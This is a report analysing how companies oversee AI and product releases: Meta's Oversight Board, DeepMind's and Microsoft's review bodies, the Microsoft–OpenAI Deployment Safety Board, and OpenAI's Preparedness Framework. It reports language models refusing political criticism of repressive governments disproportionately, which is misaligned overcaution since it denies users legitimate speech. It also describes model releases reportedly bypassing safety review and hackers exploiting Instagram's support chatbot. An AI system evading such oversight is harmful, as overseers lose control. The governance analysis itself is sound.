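The Oversight Board is not fully separate from Meta, which appoints the trustees. Meta also chose the first co-chairs and worked with them to select the other original members. Since then, the board has picked its own candidates and the trustees have appointed them. The board had 20 members in July 2026, according to the Oversight Board (2026).

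The trust also protects only the money already in it. Meta has paid over $280 million so far and committed in 2024 to at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026). In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing sources, that Meta had cut the budget significantly, might stop funding the board after 2028 and was referring fewer cases. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) adds that ending all funding was not Meta's preferred option, and that Meta and the board were discussing a split in which the board would serve other platforms and find its own funding.

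In May Meta agreed to fund the board through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, puts the extra funding at $13 million. Carozza, a co-chair, writes in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta also renewed its promise to refer difficult cases. But according to Tolomia, the board had received only half of the money for 2028 because talks about its future were continuing.

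### What Meta has carried out

By May 2026 the board had issued more than 200 binding rulings. In its five-year report, the board says that Meta has kept its promise to honor them. The board has an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable because a user would notice if Meta failed to restore their post. The board has forced Meta to change course less often than the number of rulings suggests. In some cases it upholds Meta's decision, and in others, which it calls summary decisions, Meta has already reversed itself after the board picked the case.

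The board's policy advice reaches far more people than its binding rulings. Meta had told the board that the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", led to more removals under its rules than any other word. The board recommended that Meta stop automatically removing posts that used it near the name of a person or group the company considers dangerous. After Meta adopted most of this advice, the board's data team found that the number of daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent. News events could account for some of the rise, but the recommendation, which Meta was free to refuse, probably still affected more speech than most of the binding rulings.

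According to the same report, from December 2025, Meta has implemented 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The board's home page still gives 60 percent of 250, apparently an older count that also includes work in progress.

The 75 percent figure counts small and large changes equally, and a recommendation can be implemented without solving the original problem. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to develop a way to measure how well it protects elections and to publish the figures. In June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had an eight-part framework, and the board's report describes the recommendation as implemented. But in October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta had still not established public metrics showing whether its enforcement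 works.

Meta has also made some of its largest policy changes without the board. In January 2025 it ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) quotes the board's complaint that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta later asked the board for advice on expanding to other countries its Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. In March 2026 the board warned that the notes were not a proper substitute for fact-checking. By September Meta was testing them as a possible replacement in 16 Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

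### Whether its remit covers Meta's AI

The board can rule on AI-generated material once somebody posts it. In September 2026 it ordered Meta to remove a fake video of a British local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*). The bylaws define content as what users create on Facebook or Instagram, and they exclude private messages and everything on WhatsApp and Messenger. The board therefore cannot review an answer from Meta's chatbot unless a user posts it, and no clause lets it rule on a model or delay a release.

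The board instead publishes research and guidance on AI products. In July 2026 it reported on language models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The models refused requests for political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as requests about more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The board is also preparing a white paper on chatbots for teenagers. It wants to work with AI companies, but that would require changes to its legal documents, and as of May Meta had not acted on the idea.

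### Whether binding power keeps a board alive

Google's council is weak evidence that ethics boards need binding power, because it collapsed before giving any advice that Google could ignore. A council able to block products would probably have provoked a fiercer fight over its members. The way Google set up the council better explains its collapse. Google chose all eight members and could end the council by editing a web page. Meta also had a large say in choosing its board's first members, but the board's charter would have made it harder for Meta to give in to a campaign against one of them. Meta could not have dismissed that member for unpopular opinions or taken back the board's money.

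At Axon, a binding vote would have stopped the pilot that the board rejected, but not the plan for schools, which Axon never submitted. The board needed an enforceable rule requiring Axon to submit every such product before announcing it. Axon had accepted a duty to consult the board, but members could enforce it only by resigning, which they could do only once. The resignations may have worked, since Axon halted the project, although a public backlash was under way at the same time.

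Meta bypassed its board in much the same way in January 2025, and the board criticized the company publicly and kept working. Binding power may have given members a reason to stay, since they could still decide cases after Meta had ignored their policy advice. They also had fixed terms, and pay that did not depend on Meta's approval, so the comparison can't show which of the three mattered.

The board's binding power has not secured its future. Meta has so far funded it with money committed in advance, and has discussed paying nothing after 2028. A company can get rid of a binding board without defying a ruling, by referring fewer cases, shrinking the budget and waiting for the money to run out.

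The board's narrow scope may explain both its power and its survival. *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight* (Chu, 2026) lists narrow jurisdiction and limited independence among the board's weaknesses. But the narrow scope also makes it inexpensive for Meta to comply. Dividing the whole $280 million by 200 rulings gives about $1.4 million per ruling. That overstates the cost of a ruling, since the money also paid for policy advice, but restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing by comparison. Meta kept the final say on matters that affect its whole business, such as fact-checking. Refusing a model release would be a decision of that kind. Delaying one important model by a few months could cost a large developer more than Meta has spent on the board since it began.

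## Internal review at DeepMind and Microsoft

A committee inside a company can begin its review while engineers are still deciding what to release and in what form, whereas Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts that are already online. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, has described in some detail one such internal review, of AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. DeepMind released AlphaFold in 2021.

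### The release of AlphaFold

*How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to evaluate DeepMind's projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members came from machine learning, ethics, safety, engineering, security and policy. The Next Web (2023) lists much the same fields in an article on Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, so the mix had apparently changed little by June 2023.

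In 2020 DeepMind was preparing AlphaFold for CASP, a biennial assessment in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have recently determined. Staff realized that the system might solve protein structure prediction, and that they lacked the expertise to judge many of the possible consequences. They consulted more than 30 leading figures in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields.

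One worry was that someone could use AlphaFold to do harm with proteins. DeepMind began cautiously, but its discussions with the experts suggested that the system would not make such harm meaningfully easier, because many practical barriers would remain. Future advances would need a new evaluation. Many of the experts also argued strongly for free and widespread access because the system was useful to many fields.

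DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded the company to keep them and label them clearly. Leaving them out might have saved biologists from wasting months on a wrong structure. However, a low score often marks a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape, which is useful to know. A rule against publishing unreliable results would have made this release worse, and DeepMind needed people who use protein structures to see why.

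The committee then endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open-source code, and built a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database first covered every protein in the human body and later grew to over 200 million structures. The experts had also warned that the system could widen gaps between well-funded and neglected fields, so DeepMind formed partnerships with groups working on neglected diseases.

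DeepMind's review was almost entirely about the long-range effects of new knowledge, which an American research ethics committee would have had to disregard.

However, the case is weak evidence that the committee could restrain the company. The account comes from five DeepMind employees writing about one of the laboratory's greatest successes. It includes no minutes, votes or dissent, and "endorsed" leaves open whether DeepMind could have gone ahead without the committee. AlphaFold was also an easy case, because DeepMind gained prestige and gave up little by giving it away. A refusal to launch a profitable product would be stronger evidence. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that reviewers regularly suggested research to change or slow down, but they give no example.

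As of September 2022, they knew of no misuse or harm. That is somewhat reassuring, but DeepMind had no way to recall the code if the experts had been wrong.

### Google DeepMind's later review bodies

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to form Google DeepMind. The new company's Responsibility and Safety Council appears to be advisory, since it makes recommendations on whether to continue developing or deploying a model, and on what safety and ethics conditions. A separate AGI Safety Council works on extreme risks from future systems that could match people across most intellectual tasks.

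The company's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, is stricter about models that reach a capability threshold. These models may go on general release only after an appropriate governance body has judged the safety case adequate. The framework lists the two councils and a Google-wide compliance council as examples of such bodies.

A refusal under this rule binds the team that wants to launch. It is much less clear whether it binds Google's leadership, because the framework neither sets out a procedure for overriding a refusal nor promises that executives won't do so. The bodies are part of the company, which can also rewrite the framework. A model below every threshold, such as the one that marks down job applicants with foreign names, needs no approval under this rule. It goes through the ordinary review, where the council only makes recommendations.

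### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft has a procedure that would catch the recruitment model, because it starts from what a system is for. Since 2019 employees have had to refer a project to the company's Office of Responsible AI if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect somebody's legal position or life opportunities, such as getting a job or a loan
- cause physical or psychological injury
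- threaten human rights

The referral works like a rule check, since a project either meets one of these descriptions or doesn't. Specialists in the office then conduct an ethics review, in which they examine the particular case and can set requirements beyond Microsoft's general standard. Executives keep the final authority, because a council led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer sits above the office.

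In its best-known refusal, Microsoft declined to sell facial recognition to a California police force that wanted it in officers' cars and body cameras to check anyone they stopped. Brad Smith, the company's president, said in 2019 that Microsoft refused because the software, trained mostly on pictures of white men, would have led police to hold too many innocent women and members of minorities for questioning. Microsoft has allowed other products on conditions. For instance, customers must apply to use its tool for imitating a person's voice, and they need the speaker's consent.

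Microsoft's 2024 transparency report records more than 900 referrals since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. Nearly 70 percent of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. These figures show that employees use the procedure but not how strict it is, since 300 referrals could lead to 100 refusals or none.

The procedure also relies on project teams to recognize their own work as sensitive and report it. A team in a hurry may decide that its product doesn't qualify, and then the reviewers will never hear of it. Microsoft's joint board with OpenAI ran into this kind of problem.

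### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and sold products built on its models, so either company could release a new model to the public. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Microsoft described the board in a 2023 response to the British government. A model that reached one of the capability thresholds the companies had defined was to go to the board before its first release or before its use in a further product. The review included trying to discover what the model could do. By the time of Microsoft's response, the board had examined several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023.

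Microsoft presented the safety board as a precaution taken well ahead of any law. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board of directors until November 2023, was more critical. In a deposition that Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom, she said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests the reviews improved somewhat.

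A joint board could have an advantage over an internal one because each company can watch the other. But Microsoft and OpenAI both wanted to sell the models. If Microsoft ignored the board, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would have had to confront the company that supplied most of OpenAI's money and computing power.

### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard from others at the company that the joint board had not approved the test beforehand. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, repeats the allegation and adds that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the test. Hagey relied on insider accounts.

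Microsoft first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model. It then told The New York Times that some of the results had come from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the joint board had reviewed and approved the test only after it began.

Microsoft's admission is better evidence than any of the insider accounts because it went against the company's interest and reversed an earlier denial. It establishes that the test started without approval, but not what Altman knew at the time, or whether somebody at Microsoft skipped the review deliberately or thought a small test didn't need one. Microsoft's description of the board refers to a model's "first release", and people can disagree over whether an experiment on a few users counts. Either way, the users in India were given an unreviewed model.

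### What OpenAI's directors were told

The second dispute is about what Altman told the directors. According to Hagey, in the winter of 2022 he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

Toner made a broader complaint on a podcast in May 2024. As quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Toner also said that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT without warning them.

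OpenAI's answer rests mainly on an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. A committee of new directors commissioned it after the old board fired Altman in November 2023 and OpenAI rehired him within days. In its March 2024 summary of the investigation, OpenAI said that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require removal. That finding does not rule out inaccurate reports about safety reviews, because such reports can cause directors to lose trust in a chief executive even if they have no particular worry about the product. OpenAI published only the summary, and did not say in it how many of the three enhancements the joint board had approved.

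### The testimony about GPT-4 Turbo

A third episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. It came up in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had said the company's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who was then, or had previously been, the company's general counsel. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes a wider complaint that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".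 Murati said these criticisms were about management.

This is first-hand evidence of what Altman told Murati, but weaker evidence of what the lawyers had told Altman, who might have misunderstood them.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had included the episode in a 52-page memo for the independent directors before they fired Altman. Under oath in October 2025, Sutskever acknowledged that all the screenshots in that part of the memo had come from Murati. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* also records that Sutskever had never spoken to Kwon about it, and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint board or whether Altman had opposed a review. Sutskever had thought so at the time, but "through secondhand knowledge".

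The memo adds almost nothing to Murati's testimony, even though two senior people appear to be making the same accusation. The memo also does not rule out that Altman misdescribed the lawyers' view and the joint board reviewed the model anyway.

Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer was assuming the lawyer's facts were true. His opinion about what directors should tolerate is sensible, but it doesn't help establish what happened.

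Some coverage has conflated two of the episodes. The Next Web reports that Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified about a launch of GPT-4 Turbo "in India" without safety board review. But the India test took place in 2022, and OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Piedmont Exedra's longer report of her testimony doesn't mention India, but it quotes her as saying that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

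In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI had argued the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company. The court could decide whether OpenAI's leaders were liable to Musk without deciding which models the joint board had approved. The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes what Toner, Murati and McCauley said about safety reviews.

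### How overseers could have checked

To settle these disputes, the directors needed to know only whether a particular group of people had given approval, and on what date. They did not have to make a difficult judgement about whether a model was dangerous.

| Disputed question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the joint board approve the India test before it began? | The date of approval and the date on which the first user reached the model |
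| Which of the three enhancements to GPT-4 did it approve? | A separate decision for each enhancement |
| Had the lawyers agreed that GPT-4 Turbo could skip review? | The lawyers' opinion, in writing and signed |

Research ethics committees have to keep minutes of this kind for each study. For an AI company, minutes would not be enough, because they only cover cases that reach the reviewers. A director who finds no entry for a model can't tell whether the reviewers refused it, forgot to record their decision or never heard of it. The company can remove most of this doubt by treating a missing entry as a missing approval. Staff who want to launch then have a reason to make sure the entry exists.

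The GPT-4 Turbo episode points to another gap. A decision that a model needs no review has the same effect as an approval, and it is easier to get because it takes one conversation instead of a meeting. It should go in the same log as approvals, with the reason and the name of the person who made it. The joint board's thresholds made such decisions unavoidable, since somebody had to judge whether each new version had reached a threshold.

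Directors also have to be able to read the log without going through the chief executive. OpenAI's directors were supposed to oversee Altman, but they depended on him for information about the safety reviews. When they began to have doubts, they asked Sutskever for screenshots. He sent his memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he feared Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Whether or not that fear was justified, a log that management could edit would not have helped.

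Even a complete log contains only what people entered in it. To find an unreported launch, somebody has to compare the log with an independent list of the models that outside users can reach, which a company could draw up from its servers. If the list has six models or major features in use and the log has five approvals, the directors know which one to ask about. The list would include a small test in another country, which a director reading the news would probably miss. For a joint board, the list has to cover both companies' servers, since Microsoft ran the India test on its own product.

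This comparison reveals an unapproved launch only after it has happened. To prevent one, the company could require a log entry number before issuing release credentials, much as American funding agencies require certified approval before a study starts.

OpenAI has since given a committee of directors the power to halt a release, and that committee will need the same information. The old directors used a stronger power when they dismissed Altman, the chief executive. They said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid". This failed to persuade OpenAI's executives and employees, and within days the directors agreed to resign and reinstate him. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Employees might have backed Altman anyway, because their jobs and shares were at stake, but the directors would have had a better case if they could have shown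 staff a list of approvals with two of the three missing.

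## Meta's automation of product risk review

OpenAI's former directors could not check for themselves which models the safety reviewers had approved. Since 2020, an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required Meta to keep a list of approvals, at least for privacy. In 2025 Meta began moving most of its product reviews from people to software.

### What the FTC order requires

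In 2019 the US government accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking an earlier privacy settlement. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. Two commissioners voted against the deal because they thought it didn't go far enough, according to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to review every new or modified product, service or practice that uses personal information before launching it. The review must cover the risks to that information, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice and a chance to consent. Meta must then record the result, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection.

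Riskier changes also need a written report, called a Privacy Review Statement. Such changes include completely new products, products for minors and anything involving health, financial or biometric data. The statement must list every known safeguard the company chose not to use, with the reason for each. The Common Rule requires less, since a research ethics committee can approve a study without recording why.

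Each quarter, Meta's compliance officers send the statements and a list of all privacy decisions to the chief executive and an outside assessor, and the FTC can ask for a copy. Meta picks the assessor, but the FTC can reject its choice, and the assessor can be removed only if a committee of independent directors agrees. The assessor reports on the privacy programme every two years and may not rely mainly on management's word. The chief executive and the compliance officers also certify every quarter that the programme complies. According to an FTC fact sheet, this exposes Mark Zuckerberg personally to civil and criminal penalties.

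The order requires Meta to carry out and document the review, but the review may end in a "recommendation", and nothing in the order requires Meta to stop a launch after a rejection. Meta would still need safeguards against any material risk it had identified. The order also covers only personal information, so a change that spreads falsehoods needs no review unless it affects how Meta handles users' data.

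The order also does not require a person to do the review. It directs the company to adjust its programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods" of controlling risk. On its face, the order would not stop Meta from handing reviews to software, provided the reviews still assessed the risks properly.

### What Meta changed in 2025

Until recently, product teams at Meta needed approval from human reviewers before sending an update to billions of users. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. They drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees.

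Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself checks that it has met these requirements before launch. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

The documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*, citing The Information, adds that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches and have only an advisory role.

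Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, as saying "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." Sherman said that people write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, that software applies them, and that anything the software flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person. He also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

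Both accounts describe a rule check replacing case-by-case judgement. People at Meta still exercise judgement when they write the rules, but they do so before they have seen the product. The more important difference between the accounts is who sends a case to a human reviewer. According to NPR's documents, the product team does this, whereas Sherman says the software does. But the software can only flag what it can find in the team's answers and documents, so much depends on the team either way.

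That is a weak point, for the same reason as at Microsoft, where project teams must refer their own work. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts", and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta also evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

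By March 2026 Meta was describing a larger role for AI. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Michel Protti (2026), who runs the programme, writes that in most cases AI does "a first pass" and experts double-check it. He wants manual processes to be "the fallback". The AI also fills in some of the paperwork. This saves time, but if the AI describes a product incorrectly on the form, it may then approve the product based on that error. An expert could catch this, but Protti doesn't say how many of the first passes the experts check, or how closely.

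### A change that passes every question

In a hypothetical messaging app, people can leave a group chat without anyone noticing. The product team wants the app to notify the group whenever someone leaves and include a button for inviting them back. The questions below are invented, though several follow the FTC's examples of riskier changes.

| Question on the form | Truthful answer |
|---|---|
| Does the change collect new personal information? | No |
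| Does it share information with another company? | No |
| Can anyone see information they couldn't see before? | No, members can already look up who is in the group |
| Is the product aimed at minors? | No |
| Does it involve health, financial or biometric data? | No |
| Does it allow posts that the rules used to forbid? | No |

The software approves the change immediately. A week after the launch, a woman who has moved out of her violent husband's home leaves the chat she shared with his relatives. The app notifies all of them that she has left, and three of them invite her back that evening. Under the old design, her husband might not have noticed for weeks. The product team answered every question truthfully and broke no rule. A reviewer who had worked with abuse victims might have asked who would need to leave a group quietly, and the team could then have dropped the notification.

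The company can now add a question about whether a change draws attention to something people could previously find only by looking for it. That would catch the next feature of this kind. But the company can improve the form this way only after someone has been harmed, and only if the complaint reaches the people who write the questions.

A human reviewer could have missed the problem too, especially after reading dozens of forms that week, and software is better at finding some faults. The FTC's May 2023 *Order to Show Cause* describes errors in Messenger Kids, a chat app in which children under 13 were supposed to talk only to contacts their parents had approved. For about a year, until July 2019, a child with an Android device could start a group chat with several contacts at once, and the app didn't check whether those contacts had approval to chat with one another. Someone reviewing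 a description of the design would have seen nothing wrong, because the fault was in the code. Protti writes that Meta's system now looks for "coding gaps" during development, and such a tool might have found the missing check.

### The case for automation

Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and Protti writes that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that reviewers can handle only a limited amount of work, so a company that wants both speed and quality will have to rely more on AI, but that people still have to check the systems. Faster review can also make users safer, because a new safety feature is a product change too and may otherwise have to wait for a reviewer.

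Fixed rules also give the same answer to the same facts, whereas British ethics committees split nine to three over an identical trial. Software can also keep applying a rule after launch. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes privacy controls that Meta builds into the point where its systems access data. A reviewer who approves a design has to trust engineers to follow it, but a control in the code can block a forbidden use when somebody attempts it. However, a badly written rule fails in every case it covers, while one careless reviewer affects only some of them.

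An automated process can also log every questionnaire and decision without anyone having to remember to do so. But even a complete log can contain little information. For the group chat, it would contain six answers of "no" and an approval, while minutes of a meeting might have recorded that one reviewer was uneasy.

The most attractive argument for automation is that it frees reviewers for the hard cases. Suppose a company does 30,000 reviews a year and its staff spend two hours on each, for a total of 60,000 hours. If software takes over 90 percent of the reviews, 3,000 remain. The reviewers can spend 20 hours on each of these if the company keeps all its staff, but only 10 if it dismisses half of them.

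In October 2025 Meta let go more than 100 people in its risk organization, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing The New York Times. Protti told employees in a memo that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes the company's explanation that "we don't need as many roles". The remaining reviewers may have more time for each hard case than before, but Meta has taken part of the gain from automation as savings on staff. Extra time also doesn't help with a case like the group chat, which looks easy and so never reaches them.

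### Missing error rates

Protti says the new process is faster and more accurate, but gives no error rate for the software or for the people who previously did the work.

Meta has published figures for content moderation, which is a different task from product risk review. In November 2026 it said that its newer AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when removing posts that break its rules, and found 10 percent more violations, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Employees had told The Guardian that the same shift to AI was "a mess". The 90 percent in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) also refers to moderation and is unrelated to NPR's figure. Neither Meta's moderation figures nor the employees' criticism is much evidence about product review, because a moderator compares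 an existing post with a rule, while a product reviewer has to predict what people will do with a feature that nobody has used yet.

Meta could estimate an error rate from its audits, but random checks are poor at finding rare harms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software approves 27,000 changes a year and 27 of them do serious harm. If auditors re-examine a random 2 percent, their sample has a 58 percent chance of containing none of the 27. A clean audit would therefore be weak evidence that the system was safe. Auditors would learn more by tracing complaints back to the approvals.

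Individual failures are also hard to interpret. In 2026 hackers used a flaw in Instagram's AI support chatbot to send password reset links to email addresses that Instagram had not verified. They compromised up to 20,225 accounts over about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. Android Authority reported that Meta disabled the chatbot and promised a "comprehensive review". The breach is evidence against automated review only if software approved the recovery tool and human reviewers would probably have stopped it.

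The old process also had problems. The assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, found in its first report in July 2021 that the foundations of the privacy programme were in place but that "substantial additional work is required". The FTC redacted the findings on privacy review in its public documents. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes a version of the assessment in which even the number of documents Protiviti had examined was missing.

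### The FTC's attempt to strengthen the order

The FTC responded to Protiviti's findings in 2023, two years before NPR's report. It proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied with the order and had no material gaps. An outsider could then have held up every release. However, the assessor would have judged the programme as a whole, so a harmful product could still have been released once the programme had passed.

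Meta challenged the FTC's power to reopen the order, and an appeals court revived that challenge in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In April 2026 the government was still asking a court to let the proceedings continue (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). A separate case, in which Meta argues that the proceedings are unconstitutional, has been on hold since June 2025 (FTC, *Litigation Status Report June 2026*, 2026). Three years after the FTC proposed the restriction, Meta was still releasing products without being subject to it.

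Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) responded to the switch to software by calling on regulators and legislators to hold companies accountable. Their analysis for the privacy group EPIC, *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argues that AI is unsuited to risk assessment. Their case would be stronger with evidence that Meta's decisions had become worse, but nobody outside the company can tell without published outcomes from before and after the change.

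One way to test the software would be to give a random sample of product changes to both it and human reviewers who haven't seen its answers, publish the disagreements, and follow the products after launch. The assessor is the outsider best placed to start, because the order entitles it to a quarterly list of Meta's privacy decisions. The order gives no outsider a comparable list for youth safety or false content.

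## OpenAI's release procedure: the powers on paper

OpenAI's rules give some people the power to stop a launch, whereas the FTC's order doesn't make Meta stop one after a bad review. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group advises on each release, the chief executive decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets a committee of directors halt the release of a model even if it has passed every test.

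The framework tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. At the High threshold, a model makes an existing kind of severe harm much more likely, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical threshold, a model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

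### From test results to a recommendation

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments, oversees the process.

| Step | Who acts | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | Staff report to the SAG | The SAG finds that the model has crossed a threshold, finds that it hasn't, or asks for deeper tests |
| Safeguards Report | Staff report to the SAG | The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence on the safeguards, or finds them insufficient |
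| Release decision | The chief executive or a delegate | Release or no release |
| Oversight | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the full board | The committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it or order something different |

This procedure covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and major changes to existing models, such as publishing their weights. The SAG decides whether the framework applies in doubtful cases. Having a named body responsible for exemptions is helpful after the dispute over whether lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review.

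The first step begins with automated tests. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The SAG then looks at the rest of the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, and can ask for laboratory studies or outside experts before it decides.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the second report must list the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and the residual risk. The SAG can recommend release only if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Otherwise, it recommends stronger safeguards or different release conditions. Its options don't include refusing a release outright, whereas a research ethics committee can disapprove a study. Under the framework, the SAG should also keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

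"Sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgement. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". The 2025 version drops that level. It also drops the old method of checking safeguards, which was to rerun the capability tests on the protected model. OpenAI reasonably called that method flawed, because a model that refuses to help a tester may still help someone who gets round the refusal. But outsiders could at least check a release against a fixed risk level. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version "clearly better" but objects that it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it isn't much of a commitment.

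Fortune also reported that OpenAI might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. That leaves out several conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm the rival's release and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

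### The chief executive can decide alone

The SAG's review is advisory. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever residual risk remains.

The chief executive appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, which OpenAI says combines experience with fresh perspectives. A chief executive who dislikes a member's objections can also replace that member when the term ends. The chair makes any final decision the SAG needs, so a majority of members can't necessarily outvote the chair.

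OpenAI's framework adds "for the avoidance of doubt" that leadership can make decisions without the SAG taking part, so that the SAG cannot "filibuster". If a released model turns out to be dangerous, executives should be able to restrict it immediately, without calling a meeting. But the framework already has a fast track for urgent cases, and the clause covers releases as well as restrictions. American research rules let university officials stop a study on their own but not start one. OpenAI could similarly let executives delay or restrict a model alone but require the SAG's agreement for a release.

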